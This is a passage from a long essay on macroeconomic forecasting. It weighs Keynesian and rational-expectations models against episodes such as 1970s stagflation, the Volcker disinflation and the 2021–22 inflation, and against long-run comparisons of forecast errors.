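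Wren-Lewis's broadest evidence compares recoveries in the advanced economies as a group. They grew by around 4 percent a year after the recession of the early 1980s and by around 3 percent after those of the early 1990s and early 2000s. After 2009 they had one year at 3 percent and then four years below 2 percent, and the slowdown began when governments turned to austerity. He accepts that recoveries from financial crises are usually slow and thinks that both the crisis and austerity held back growth, but the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

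Sumner grants that the early comparisons between countries supported the Keynesians, since countries that tightened fiscal policy more grew less. But many of those countries used the euro and could not set their own monetary policy. Mark Sadowski, another market monetarist, reran the regression with only the countries that could, and the relationship between austerity and growth disappeared. Sumner takes this as proof of monetary offset.

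Monetary offset predicts that the link between budget cuts and slumps would not show up without the euro countries. A small sample can also produce that result by accident, because dropping those countries removes the deepest cuts and the worst slumps, and with them most of the variation that made the link visible. Taylor and Klingler cite several econometric studies that found little or no effect of fiscal policy on output. The best-known argument that cuts can help, made by Francesco Giavazzi and Marco Pagano in 1990, rests on two small European countries in years when interest rates had plenty of room to fall.

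The result for countries without their own monetary policy is a problem for Taylor and Klingler's explanation, which does not depend on the central bank. If cuts help by freeing resources and raising confidence, they should have helped in the euro area as well. Keynesians and market monetarists both expect cuts to do harm there, since no national central bank can respond. But the cuts may not have caused all of the harm. Some euro countries that cut hardest did so because investors had stopped lending to them, and they would have had a slump whatever their governments did with the budget.

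## When policy changes: the inflation of the 1970s and the disinflations that followed

The neoclassical critics of Keynesian economics had hardly any forecasts of their own to defend in 1946 and 2013, but they did in the 1970s and early 1980s. Economists who assumed rational expectations made predictions about unemployment and about how much ending inflation would hurt the economy, so we can test the fourth premise, that the rival forecast better or would have, against forecasts from both sides.

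### The charge of 1978

Lucas and Sargent presented *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* at a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston conference in 1978. They said that every Keynesian model contains a trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The models of the late 1960s implied that the United States could keep unemployment at 4 percent if it accepted inflation of 4 percent a year, and many economists urged the government to do so. Policy in the 1970s was inflationary on average, so according to the models the decade should have had the lowest unemployment since the 1940s. Instead it had the highest since the 1930s, which Lucas and Sargent called "econometric failure on a grand scale".

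Benjamin Friedman, a Harvard economist who discussed Lucas and Sargent's paper, thought its criticism of the Keynesian forecasts was overblown. US unemployment had fallen from 9 to 6 percent in the previous three years, while it had not fallen in Europe, where governments had followed very different fiscal policies. He granted that inflation was rising in the US and falling in Europe. Lucas and Sargent replied that they meant one specific prediction. In 1970 the leading models had predicted unemployment below 4 percent if inflation stayed at 4 percent, and the model builders had made this central to their policy advice.

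Lucas and Sargent have the stronger argument here. A three-year recovery doesn't answer them, because both sides agreed that a government could lower unemployment for a while and disagreed only about whether the gain would last. Lucas and Sargent's charge also meets the first two premises better than the one about 1946 does, because several modelling groups, not just one forecaster, made the same prediction, and the inflation certainly occurred.

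### How a trade-off can disappear

Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) had already explained how a relationship could fit the data for years and then fail as soon as a government relied on it. One of its examples is the Phillips curve, the observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Lucas uses output instead of unemployment, but the two normally move in opposite directions.

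Imagine sellers in many separate markets. Each sees the price in their own market, which is the general price level p plus a local part that reflects demand for their particular product. They want to produce more only if the local part has gone up, but they can't see the two parts separately. From past experience they expect the general level to be p̄, give or take a variance of σ², and the local part has a variance of τ². Their best estimate of the general price level is then

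$$(1-\theta)\,p_i + \theta\,\bar p, \qquad \theta = \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

where p_i is the price they see. If most price changes in the past were local, θ is close to one, and a seller who sees a higher price treats most of the rise as good news about their own trade. Let β measure how much output responds to such news. Averaging over all markets, the local parts cancel out, and

$$y - y_n = \theta\beta\,(p - \bar p)$$

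Here y is output and yₙ its normal level. Output rises above normal only when prices are higher than people expected.

Now suppose inflation has averaged π for years and nobody can predict it any better than that. The expected price level is last year's plus π, so the equation becomes

$$y - y_n = \theta\beta\,(\text{inflation} - \pi)$$

If θ = ½, β = 1 and π = 2 percent, output is 1 percent above normal in a year with 4 percent inflation and 1 percent below normal in a year with no inflation. An economist who plots these years finds a dependable line, output gap = ½ × inflation − 1. The economist therefore advises the government to keep inflation at 4 percent permanently and promises that output will stay 1 percent above normal. Once people understand the new policy, however, π rises to 4, the output gap becomes ½ × 4 − 2 = 0, and the country is left with 4 percent inflation. Nothing was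 wrong with the data, and more data from the old period would only have made the economist more confident.

The slope of the line can also change. If the new policy makes the general price level more erratic, so that σ² triples, θ drops from ½ to ¼ and even a complete surprise has only half its former effect.

Model builders had checked for this problem by adding up the effects of current and past inflation on output and seeing whether the total was zero, but Lucas showed that this test could not detect it. If half of any change in inflation carries over into the next year and people know this, the effects in the example add up to ¼, which looks like a lasting trade-off although there is none.

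This is an example of the Lucas critique, which applies to any equation fitted to decisions that depend on the policy people expect. Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasting record and expected it to improve, because forecasters kept correcting their equations for recent errors. But he argued that this skill gave no reason to trust the models when comparing policies.

Benjamin Friedman found a weakness in Lucas's theory of how sellers respond to inflation. In the theory, a cobbler who sees the price of shoes rise, and does not yet know that all prices are rising, makes more shoes. But if he sees the price of leather rise first, he thinks his costs have gone up and makes fewer. Inflation then lowers output, the opposite of the result Lucas needs. Friedman thought sellers were at least as likely to learn their costs first. Lucas and Sargent said they could answer his detailed points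 but did not do so.

Lucas's equation explains why the trade-off did not last, but not why inflation of more than 10 percent came together with the deepest slump since the 1930s. In the equation, output falls below normal only when inflation is lower than people expected, and hardly anybody can have expected more inflation than they got in 1974. To explain that year, a rational-expectations economist has to say that normal output itself fell, most plausibly because of the rise in the oil price, which is much the same explanation that Keynesians gave.

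### The race that Sargent asked for

In 1973 Sargent derived a forecasting method from rational-expectations theory. If only surprises move unemployment, then current information about money, deficits or wages cannot help predict its next movement, and the best method is to extrapolate from its own recent past. Sargent used the unemployment rates of the last three quarters and called for "horse races" against the Keynesian models.

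At the 1978 conference, McNees reported in *An Empirical Assessment of "New Theories" of Inflation and Unemployment* that he had found nobody who had taken up the challenge, so he compared the forecasts himself. The table gives the root mean squared errors of forecasts of the change in unemployment from 1970 to 1977, in percentage points. Chase, DRI and Wharton were commercial services that used large econometric models and adjusted the results by hand.

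| Forecaster | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 6 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent's equation | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Chase | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| DRI | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Wharton | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Sargent's equation ties with the services one quarter ahead and falls behind after that. The comparison isn't entirely fair to it, because the services could draw on their staff's judgement about events such as price controls. McNees therefore also compared it with a model by Ray Fair whose forecasts involved no such adjustments. Four quarters ahead, Fair's model had an error of 1.1 points against 1.3 for Sargent's equation, a difference too small to show which was better. However, Sargent's equation had the advantage of revised data that nobody had at the time. McNees also found that adding the previous quarter's gap between actual and potential output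 to Sargent's equation improved its fit by a wide margin, which should not happen if the theory is right. He judged that the case for Sargent's model "stands unproven".

In the decade that did so much damage to the Keynesian models, the one rational-expectations forecast compared with theirs was at best as accurate on unemployment. Other evidence that Lucas and Sargent cited also had a weakness. Robert Barro had found that only *unanticipated* growth in the money supply affects unemployment. To measure it, he had to assume how people forecast money growth, and he chose a rule based on its last two values plus federal spending and unemployment. Benjamin Friedman pointed out that this was the kind of arbitrary rule that Lucas and Sargent condemned the Keynesians for using, and that David Small had got a different result by treating wartime spending differently.

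The Keynesian models did much worse on wages and prices. Robert Gordon's price equation, fitted to data up to mid-1971, had a typical error of 1.0 point within that period and 2.4 points from 1971 to 1976. The forecasts that economists published in those years missed by 1.6 points. Oddly, Gordon's equation predicted too much inflation, though his measure left out food and energy, and price controls were in force for part of the time. Fair's wage equation was less accurate than a naive statistical benchmark at every horizon up to two years. McNees concluded that no wage-price model of 1970 or 1971 could adequately explain what followed.

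The model builders then revised their equations. When given the actual values of variables such as the oil price in hindsight, DRI's new model tracked 1970s inflation a year ahead with an error of half a point, whereas DRI's forecasts at the time had missed by 2.4 points. McNees was wary of this success because the models of 1970 had also fitted the past very well.

Lucas and Sargent took the constant hand adjustments as an admission that the equations were becoming less accurate descriptions of the economy. The builders of the FRB-MIT-Penn model saw things differently, according to Backhouse and Cherrier's *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling* (2019). They knew the model was messy but thought the mess let them learn from the data, and they worked in an industry whose clients paid for the adjustments. Albert Ando, one of the model's leaders, answered Lucas and Sargent that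 any small set of equations for a whole economy rests on strong approximations, which economists have to judge partly by informal means. This is a reasonable defence, but it also means that the published forecasts reflect the work of models and forecasters together, and a success in the table above may owe more to the judgement of DRI's staff than to Keynesian theory.

### The Keynesian explanation

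Keynesians could point to a run of bad luck. McNees lists price controls that the government imposed and then lifted, the end of fixed exchange rates, a quadrupling of the price of imported oil, and a new method of running monetary policy, all within a few years of the most extreme business cycle since the war. With so much happening at once, nobody could say how much each event had contributed. An oil shock can raise prices and unemployment together, but anyone who uses it as an explanation needs a separate estimate of its size, because otherwise it could explain any outcome.

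They also corrected the Phillips curve. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued in the late 1960s that the trade-off holds only for a given expected rate of inflation. In symbols,

$$\pi = \pi^e - a\,(u - u^*)$$

where π is inflation, πᵉ the rate people expect, u unemployment, and u* the "natural" rate at which inflation is just what people expected. If people come to expect 4 percent, it takes 4 percent merely to keep unemployment at u*. Wren-Lewis, in *Rereading Lucas and Sargent 1979* (2014), points out that mainstream economists were already adopting this equation when Lucas and Sargent spoke. He also notes that only one paragraph of their paper connects stagflation (inflation and unemployment rising together) with the rest of the argument, which is about method.

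Cochrane finds this too relaxed. Friedman, Phelps and Lucas had said that the Phillips curve would shift if governments exploited it, while the Keynesians changed their equations after it had shifted. He is right about who deserves the credit, but Friedman and Phelps did not need rational expectations to make the prediction. Early versions of their theory assumed that people extrapolated past inflation, and by McNees's account those versions also did poorly in 1973 to 1975. The 1970s therefore provide strong evidence against models that leave out expected inflation, but little evidence about whether people's expectations are rational.

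### What would it cost to stop?

By 1980 inflation was in double figures. The corrected Phillips curve implied that if people expect whatever inflation they had last year, the only way to bring inflation down is to hold unemployment above the natural rate for years. Sargent's *The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (1982) quotes a popular estimate that lowering inflation by one percentage point would reduce output by $220 billion, or about 9 percent of a year's output in an economy of $2,500 billion.

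Sargent thought this estimate was wrong in principle. He argued that inflation seems to have a momentum of its own only because people correctly expect the government to keep running deficits and printing money. If a government visibly and irreversibly changes these policies, expectations will change at once and inflation can stop quickly. To support this argument, he examined the hyperinflations in Austria, Hungary, Germany and Poland after the First World War.

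Austria's case is the most striking. Its government was covering around half its spending by printing money, and retail prices rose 110-fold from January 1921 to August 1922. Late that August, the League of Nations began serious talks on a rescue. The Austrian crown stopped falling almost immediately, and prices stopped rising a month later, although the government was still printing money and no agreement had been signed. In October Austria promised to balance its budget and set up a central bank that could not lend to the government without security. The number of banknotes then grew more than sixfold by the end of 1924, without renewed inflation. Sargent argues that this was because gold, foreign assets and sound commercial loans backed the new notes, whereas only the promises of a bankrupt government had backed the old ones.

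When Austria stopped its inflation, the number of people on unemployment relief rose from 38,000 in October 1922 to 153,000 the following April, an increase equal to nearly 2 percent of the population, and then halved by October. Sargent could not say how much of this the stabilisation had caused and how much came from the break-up of the Austro-Hungarian empire. He called the loss minor next to $220 billion for each point of inflation removed, and for an inflation on that scale it clearly was. Marshall Steinbaum, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, called the historical account "terrible history and questionable economics".

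The main doubt is whether the lesson from hyperinflations applies to the United States. In a hyperinflation, people have good reason not to fix wages years ahead. American union contracts in 1980 ran for two or three years and had high expected inflation built into them. Fischer concluded in *Contracts, Credibility, and Disinflation* (1984) that such contracts rule out an immediate and costless end to inflation. Lucas and Sargent had considered the point in 1978 and thought contracts were unlikely to change their policy conclusions much.

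Sargent wrote that economists had no reliable way to predict the cost of disinflation, and that it would depend partly on how resolute and evident the government's commitment was. Others stated the rational-expectations view more boldly. Fischer reports that advance estimates of the cost ranged from virtually nothing to more than 10 percent of a year's output for each point by which inflation fell.

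### What it did cost

Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979 and began to tighten monetary policy late that year. Inflation fell from 13.6 percent in 1980 to 3.2 percent in 1983, according to Fortune (2019). Unemployment rose from 5.7 percent in the second quarter of 1979 to 7.7 percent in the third quarter of 1980 and 10.7 percent at the end of 1982, according to AIER, a free-market research institute.

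The sacrifice ratio is the output lost during a disinflation divided by the fall in inflation. A conventional calculation puts the total loss at about 20 percent of one year's output. Inflation fell 10.4 points, so the ratio is about 2. It would be somewhat higher for underlying inflation, which fell less than the headline rate. At $220 billion of lost output per point, the same fall in inflation would have been expected to reduce output by about 92 percent of one year's total. The Keynesian economist Arthur Okun's estimates implied a loss of between 36 and 108 percent.

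Both sides were wrong. The most popular Keynesian estimate was more than four times too high. The low end of Okun's range was off by 16 percentage points, and a forecast of no loss was off by 20. *What happened in the Reagan-Volker era disinflation episode?* (World Economic Forum, 2015) covers a later dispute over this record, in which each side points to the other's error. Paul Krugman said that the broad pattern, in which inflation fell during a long period of very high unemployment, was what standard Keynesian theory predicted, and that there was no sign of the painless disinflation in rational-expectations models. Blanchard and David Johnson likewise saw no "credibility miracle". Cochrane replied that the Keynesian models with extrapolated expectations had predicted many more years of unemployment than occurred.

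Volcker's was only one disinflation. *What Determines the Sacrifice Ratio?* (Ball 1994) estimates the output lost per point of inflation reduction in 65 episodes in countries with moderate inflation. The loss was smaller in fast disinflations than in gradual ones, and smaller in countries with more flexible wages. The first result fits Sargent's case for an abrupt change, but fast disinflation would lose less output even without rational expectations, as long as wages and prices respond more readily to a large shock than to a small one. Ball also observes that the US recessions of the early 1970s, mid-1970s and early 1980s all came with falling inflation and tight money. If so, part of the high unemployment that Lucas and Sargent held against Keynesian models resulted from trying to bring inflation down, as the corrected Phillips curve predicts.

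### The defence that nobody believed it

The usual rational-expectations explanation for the slump of 1982 is that people did not believe Volcker, because they had heard the government promise to end inflation before. Workers and firms kept setting wages and prices for inflation that did not come, and in Lucas's equation output falls when prices are lower than people expected.

This defence resembles those that Keynesians offered for 1946. Hagen's forecast would have been better if price controls had held or if consumers had kept their wartime habits, and the theory of costless disinflation would have been correct if Volcker had been credible. In each case an economist learns the result and then supplies the assumption that reconciles it with the theory. In Sargent's favour, he named credibility as a condition in the same paper that made the case, though Hagen had also stated his assumption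 about price controls in advance. But anyone could read in a newspaper whether price controls were still in force, whereas it is hard to observe whether people believed Volcker, and an economist who infers their belief from the size of the slump is arguing in a circle.

So the defence needs other evidence of what people believed, and there is some. In mid-1984, when inflation had been around 4 percent for over a year, the US government still had to pay more than 13 percent to borrow for ten years. Lenders evidently feared that inflation would rise again, or wanted an unusually high return for some other reason. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard looked for the shift in the Phillips curve that Lucas's argument predicts after a policy change, and found little sign of one before 1982. He did find that the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates changed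 a good deal after October 1979. Bond traders apparently noticed the new policy, while the people who set wages and prices behaved much as before.

The defence also makes it hard to see why inflation fell so fast and stayed down. Sargent's condition for a disinflation with little lost output was a binding change in budget policy, but the federal deficit more than doubled as a share of output between 1981 and 1983. By his account, the public had good reason to expect more inflation, which helps to explain the slump.

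It is also not obvious how a surprise could hold output down for so long, since people with rational expectations do not make the same mistake year after year. Lucas and Sargent answered that firms find it costly to change their workforce and equipment quickly, so one surprise can affect output for several years. Benjamin Friedman warned that with enough such costs the theory would become very hard to tell apart from the Keynesian one, in which markets fail to clear for a time.

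### The inflation that went away

The inflation of 2021 and 2022 was another test for both kinds of model. US consumer prices were 8.5 percent higher in March 2022 than a year earlier, and Cochrane, in *Inflation Past, Present, and Future*, attributed the inflation to a "helicopter drop" of $5 trillion in government money. The rate reached 9.1 percent in June 2022. It was about 3 percent a year later and still about 3 percent at the end of 2024. Unemployment never went above 4.3 percent during that period.

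The best-known forecast of a painful disinflation came from Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary who had also been one of the first to warn that inflation was coming. In June 2022 he said that containing it would take five years of unemployment at 6 percent, two years at 7.5 percent, or one year at 10 percent. Each option amounts to five "point-years" of unemployment above a natural rate of 5 percent. In the corrected Phillips curve, with a equal to one half and people expecting last year's inflation, that much unemployment lowers inflation by 2.5 points, roughly the gap between the underlying rate at the time and the Federal Reserve's target. Unemployment did not rise to any of these levels. Federal Reserve officials also overestimated unemployment, though by less. In December 2022 they expected a rate of 4.6 percent at the end of 2023, but it was still below 4 percent then.

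If people go on expecting about 2 percent inflation, the equation instead implies that inflation falls back once the original shock has passed, even with unemployment at its natural rate. A rational-expectations economist would predict the same when the central bank is credible, and bond yields are independent evidence that it was. In June 2022, with inflation at 9 percent, the government could borrow for ten years at about 3 percent, almost the reverse of 1984, when yields were far above inflation. The 2022 episode therefore gives the credibility defence some support, because long-term bond yields, which economists could observe before either outcome was known, can now account for both a disinflation that raised unemployment sharply and one that did not.

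But other explanations fit too. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, who worked with ten central banks to compare 11 economies, concluded in 2024 that broken supply chains and jumps in food and energy prices had caused most of the inflation. They thought these effects faded partly because people trusted the central banks' inflation targets. Their account combines the Keynesians' appeal to supply shocks after their forecasts failed in the 1970s with the rational-expectations economists' appeal to credibility after theirs failed in the 1980s. Perhaps both were partly right. Expecting 2 percent inflation out of habit, after thirty years of low and stable inflation, would have had the same effect as rationally trusting the Federal Reserve.

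Keynesian theory did not imply Summers's conclusion, either. In mid-2022 American employers had about two vacancies for every unemployed person. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, and the economist Andrew Figura argued that weaker demand could therefore reduce vacancies without many people losing their jobs. Blanchard, Summers and Alex Domash replied that this had never happened before, but vacancies then fell without large job losses. As with Klein and Hagen in 1945, economists who agreed that demand drives employment had made opposite forecasts.

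Expectations that stay near 2 percent had also been badly wrong while inflation was rising. In June 2021 Federal Reserve officials expected inflation of 2.1 percent in 2022, but by their preferred index it was nearly 6 percent.

Cochrane (2026), in *Inflation*, compares the episode with the fiscal theory of the price level. The theory extends the idea in Sargent's history of Austria that the value of money and government debt depends on the future taxes that back them. If the government hands out trillions that people do not expect it to recover in taxes, they spend the money until prices have risen enough to shrink the real value of the debt. Prices then stop rising, and no recession is necessary. The theory fits both the surge in inflation and its fall without a recession. This fit would be stronger evidence if economists could also have used the theory in 2020 to work out how much of the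 new debt people expected taxes to repay, because the forecast depends on that number.

### The letter of 2010

In November 2010, about two dozen economists, investors and writers published an open letter to Bernanke warning that the Federal Reserve's plan to buy $600 billion of government bonds would "risk currency debasement and inflation". Inflation rose above 3 percent in 2011, when oil was expensive, but it was below the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target for most of the following decade. When Bloomberg asked the signers about the letter in 2014, those who replied stood by it, and some said they had warned only of a risk. Like the 350 economists of 2012, the signers had given no number or date.

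Keynesians sometimes cite the letter as a failure of rational-expectations economics, but it mentions no model. Its signers ranged from the macroeconomist John Taylor, who had built models with rational expectations, to fund managers and the historian Niall Ferguson. Their warning sounds more like the old view that more money means higher prices. Under Sargent's theory, a central bank can create money without raising prices if it buys sound assets, as Austria's did after 1922, when notes multiplied sixfold and prices held steady. The bond purchases would therefore have been inflationary only if people had doubted that taxes would ever back the bonds. Rational-expectations economists can fairly disown the letter, for much the same reason that Keynesians can disown Hagen's forecast of 8 million unemployed.

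## Forecast accuracy measured over many years

The episodes discussed so far are imperfect evidence because they are the memorable ones. Economists remember 1946, 1974 and 2013 because a forecast failed badly or well-known people quarrelled about it, and they forget the quarters in which every forecaster was half a point out. A fairer test of the fourth premise, that the rival forecast better, is to score all the forecasts a model produced over many years.

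### How to score a forecaster

The usual score is the root mean squared error, or RMSE, the measure behind the figures for the CBO's typical miss. As a formula:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\text{actual}_t - \text{forecast}_t)^2}$$

Suppose output grows by 3, 2, 4 and −1 percent in four successive years, and a model's forecasts were 3, 3, 3 and 2. The errors are 0, −1, 1 and −3. Their squares add up to 11 and average 2.75, and the square root of that average, the root-mean-square error (RMSE), is 1.66 percentage points. The average size of the errors is smaller, 1.25 points, because squaring gives extra weight to large errors. The recession year accounts for 9 of the 11, so a single recession can determine which of two models has the lower RMSE. It also makes no sense to compare one model's RMSE from calm years with another's from turbulent ones.

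A score of 1.66 is hard to judge on its own, so economists compare it with the scores of naive benchmarks. Suppose growth was 3 percent in the year before the test began and had averaged 3 percent in the past.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual growth | 3 | 2 | 4 | −1 | |
| The model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.66 |
| Same as last year | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.74 |
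| Past average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.12 |
| Average of these four years | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.87 |

The model beats all of them. The last row is the best possible constant forecast, but only someone who already knew the four growth figures could have made it. That person could also have fitted a cubic curve, which has four adjustable coefficients and so can pass exactly through the four figures and score an RMSE of zero. Extending the curve by one more year gives a forecast that output will fall by 23 percent. This is why economists prefer out-of-sample tests, in which they estimate a model on one stretch of data and score it on a later stretch.

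Information from the future can leak into these tests too. Statisticians revise growth figures, as they did for 2013, so a test that uses the revised figures includes information nobody had at the time. A real-time test uses the figures as they stood on the day of the forecast. Testers can also give a model an unfair advantage by supplying the actual future values of government purchases or the oil price. And the economist who designed the model may already have known about the recession used to test it. Only forecasts issued before the event avoid this last problem, and long runs of them are rare.

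### Klein's model and the year 1948

Lawrence Klein's work at the Cowles Commission led to a sixteen-equation model, which he fitted to interwar data. *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947* (Christ, 1951) reports Andrew Marshall's test of the model on 1946 and 1947. Marshall rejected several equations. The one for consumer spending gave figures about 15 percent too low in both years. Another overestimated 1947 output by $38 billion, when the actual figure was $87 billion in 1934 prices. Klein was still working on the model when he forecast the postwar boom in 1945, so these failures do not prove that his forecast was luck, but they are a reason to give the model less credit for it.

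Carl Christ, also at Cowles, replaced or repaired the rejected equations. He added people's money holdings to the consumption equation, because the real money stock at the start of 1946 and 1947 was about twice its prewar peak. Hagen's critics had complained about much the same omission. Christ then estimated the equations on data up to 1947, leaving out the war years, and forecast 1948. He compared his forecasts with two naive rules, one assuming no change from 1947 and the other assuming that each variable would change by as much as it had the year before. The output and spending figures are in billions of 1934 dollars.

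| 1948 | Actual | Model | No change | Same change as last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private output | 90.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Consumer spending | 82.8 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 76.9 |
| Private employment (millions) | 52.1 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Price level (1934 = 1) | 2.03 | 2.17 | 1.88 | 2.19 |
| Private wage bill (billions, current dollars) | 114.7 | 107.6 | 104.7 | 117.9 |

The model wrongly forecast another depression, predicting a 17 percent fall in private output for a year in which output rose by about 3 percent. Each naive rule was more accurate than the model on seven of the thirteen variables. Christ concluded that the model did no better than the "incomparably cheaper" rules.

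Nine of his ten estimated equations had passed a test of whether they fitted 1948 as well as they had fitted the past. The test was lenient because, with only 22 years of data, it allowed each equation a very wide margin. The investment equation passed despite putting net investment at $10.3 billion when the true figure was $1.9 billion, because its margin was nearly $22 billion either way. Only the repaired consumption function failed. Errors that are tolerable in individual equations can also feed into each other when the forecaster solves all the equations together.

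Christ noticed that the no-change rule tended to be more accurate for variables that moved less than usual in 1948, and the model for those that moved more. That is almost bound to happen, but it matters to a forecaster who cares mainly about turning points. He also argued that a model could be worth having even if a naive rule forecast equally well, because economists cannot use the rule to compare policies. One year is a very small sample. Christ was testing his own revision of a colleague's model, with advice from Klein, so he had no obvious reason to want the no-change rule to do well.

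### Seven models and a mechanical rule

Over the next two decades, the results depended on what the models were compared with. Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, describes three tests of the Klein-Goldberger model, a yearly model that followed Klein's first one. Christ found it less accurate than naive rules, but Daniel Suits found a later version more accurate than the same rules. Jon Cunnyngham then found the model less accurate than an autoregression, which forecasts a variable from its own recent values using weights estimated from past data.

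Cooper's own comparison was much larger, covering seven quarterly models of the US economy, all built around the components of spending. He estimated them all on the same data, from 1949 to 1960, then forecast each of the next twenty quarters one quarter ahead, using the actual values of variables determined outside the models. He compared these forecasts with those from an autoregression for each variable. He insisted on new data because Milton Friedman had argued that a close fit to old data partly reflects the investigator's persistence.

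Over the forecast period, the autoregression predicted 18 of the 33 variables more accurately than any of the seven models. The most successful model, Fromm's, came first on seven. Models did better on some important variables: Fromm's gave the best forecasts of real GNP, and models also gave the best forecasts of inventories and of investment in plant and equipment. The autoregression was best for most interest rates, wages, employment and most price indexes. Cooper concluded that the models were "not, in general, superior to purely mechanical methods of forecasting".

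Cooper also tested whether each equation's coefficients had changed between the two periods. Almost all of those on the spending side had. Lucas would soon write about this kind of instability, but he attributed it to changes in policy, whereas Cooper's test could not identify a cause. Most of the price equations passed, but equations of that type failed badly in the 1970s, so passing a stability test in years of low inflation was a poor guide to how they would perform later.

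Stephen Goldfeld of Princeton, who had built one of the seven models, replied in the discussion printed with Cooper's paper. His best point was about the horizon. A one-quarter forecast starts from last quarter's actual figures, and since most economic quantities change little in three months, an autoregression can hardly go far wrong. Few people who pay for forecasts want them for only the next three months. Goldfeld gave the average errors in forecasts of real GNP from 1955 to 1966, in billions of dollars, for an autoregression and for the model of the Office of Business Economics, part of the Commerce Department:

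| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 3.60 | 6.93 | 9.55 | 11.39 | 13.17 | 14.43 |
| Commerce Department model | 2.35 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.92 | 5.42 | 5.82 |

The autoregression's error quadruples over six quarters, while the model's grows about two and a half times. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy. They come from simulations, which normally use the actual values of government spending and other outside variables, and the simulation period must overlap with the data used to estimate the equations. Goldfeld himself acknowledged that models get undue credit in such tests for variables that are hard to forecast.

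Goldfeld also objected to how Cooper had adapted his model. Cooper had estimated the spending equations in current dollars instead of constant dollars, and had turned a model of half-yearly changes into one of quarterly levels. The choice of which variables to take as given could also change the models' ranking. When Goldfeld removed the stock market and currency equations from a version of the FRB-MIT model and took those variables as given, its mean squared error for GNP fell from 12.2 to 9.9 over 1958 to 1968, but rose from 9.6 to 12.4 over 1963 to 1968.

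In the discussion, Goldfeld cites a study of US models by Evans, Haitovsky and Treyz. It found that the forecasts model builders issued in advance, using manual adjustments and guesses about the variables the models take from outside, were often more accurate than later runs with the true values and no adjustments. If so, the forecasters' judgement improved accuracy more than perfect knowledge of those variables would have.

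Most of the people defending the models had a stake in them. Michael McCarthy, one of the critics of Cooper's paper, was at the Wharton School, which had its own model among the seven Cooper tested. Cooper had no model of his own among them, but as an outsider he probably misrepresented some of them. The economist Ray Fair later proposed that a model's owners should make its forecasts, since they know it best, but conceded that everyone else would then have to trust them not to cheat.

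### A direct contest between the two kinds

None of these tests compared an aggregate Keynesian model with one built on rational expectations. McNees made that comparison in 1978, but Sargent's rational-expectations model was a single equation for unemployment. By the 2000s, economists could estimate and run complete rational-expectations models. The best known is a New Keynesian DSGE model that Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published in 2007. It uses seven series of US data: output, consumption, investment, wages, hours worked, inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate.

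Fair, who teaches at Yale, has been building models since the late 1960s and has stayed in the older tradition. His model has separate equations for services, other consumer goods, housing, imports and so on, and uses past values of the variables in place of people's expectations. In the theory behind it, households and firms plan ahead, but their expectations can be wrong. Unemployment appears when firms want less labour than households had planned to sell, even if prices are not sticky. Demand has a considerable effect on output. In the international version, increasing government purchases by 1 percent of GDP raises output by 2.1 percent after a year, 1.9 percent after two years and 1.0 percent after six.

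Fair (2009), in *Has Macro Progressed?*, gives the only direct comparison he knew of between his kind of model and a DSGE model, which came from a 2006 paper by Del Negro, Schorfheide, Smets and Wouters. He compared the models' out-of-sample errors for real GDP, in percent. He forecast his model's exogenous variables with autoregressions, so its forecasts did not use those variables' actual future values.

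| Quarters ahead | Fair's model | DSGE model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.62 |
| 8 | 1.84 | 6.05 |

On these figures, the DSGE model's error is twice that of Fair's model after one year and more than three times as large after two. The result strongly favors critics of rational expectations, but there are several reasons for caution. Fair made the comparison and owns the winning model. The two test periods were similar but not identical, which matters because a single recession can decide a score. Fair also said that this was only one example and asked for more.

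The CBO's record gives a rough benchmark. Its RMSE for growth over two years was about 1.3 points a year, which adds up to an error of about 2.6 percent in the level of output at the end. A typical error of 6 percent is far worse. It looks more like a defect in one early DSGE model than the normal performance of DSGE models, and later evidence supports this. Fair's 1.84 percent is much better than the CBO's error, perhaps because the test period was easy or because his equations benefited from hindsight, since he had been choosing and revising them for decades while looking at the same economy.

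Fair also gave reasons to expect DSGE models to forecast badly. The Smets-Wouters model lumps cars together with haircuts, and houses with factories. It leaves out imports, although part of any rise in American spending goes to foreign goods. It ignores household wealth, and it measures real consumption by dividing spending by the price index for GDP instead of the one for consumer goods. He thought it unrealistic to assume that people clever enough to have rational expectations would use such a crude model to form them.

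### What DSGE forecasts add to past values

A comparison of RMSEs can miss something. A forecast with the larger error may still contain information that the better one lacks. Fair and the economist Robert Shiller worked out a way to check for this, which they set out in *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models* (Fair and Shiller 1990). Take two sets of forecasts, A and B, and estimate

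$$\text{actual growth} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{forecast A} + \gamma \times \text{forecast B} + \text{error}$$

If β, the coefficient on forecast A, is positive and γ, the coefficient on forecast B, is zero, B adds nothing to A. If both are positive, the best forecast combines the two. If neither differs from zero, neither forecast is useful. Fair and Shiller first used this method in *Econometric Modeling as Information Aggregation* (1987) to compare Fair's model with purely statistical ones. Fair's model did better, though here too the model's developer helped run the comparison.

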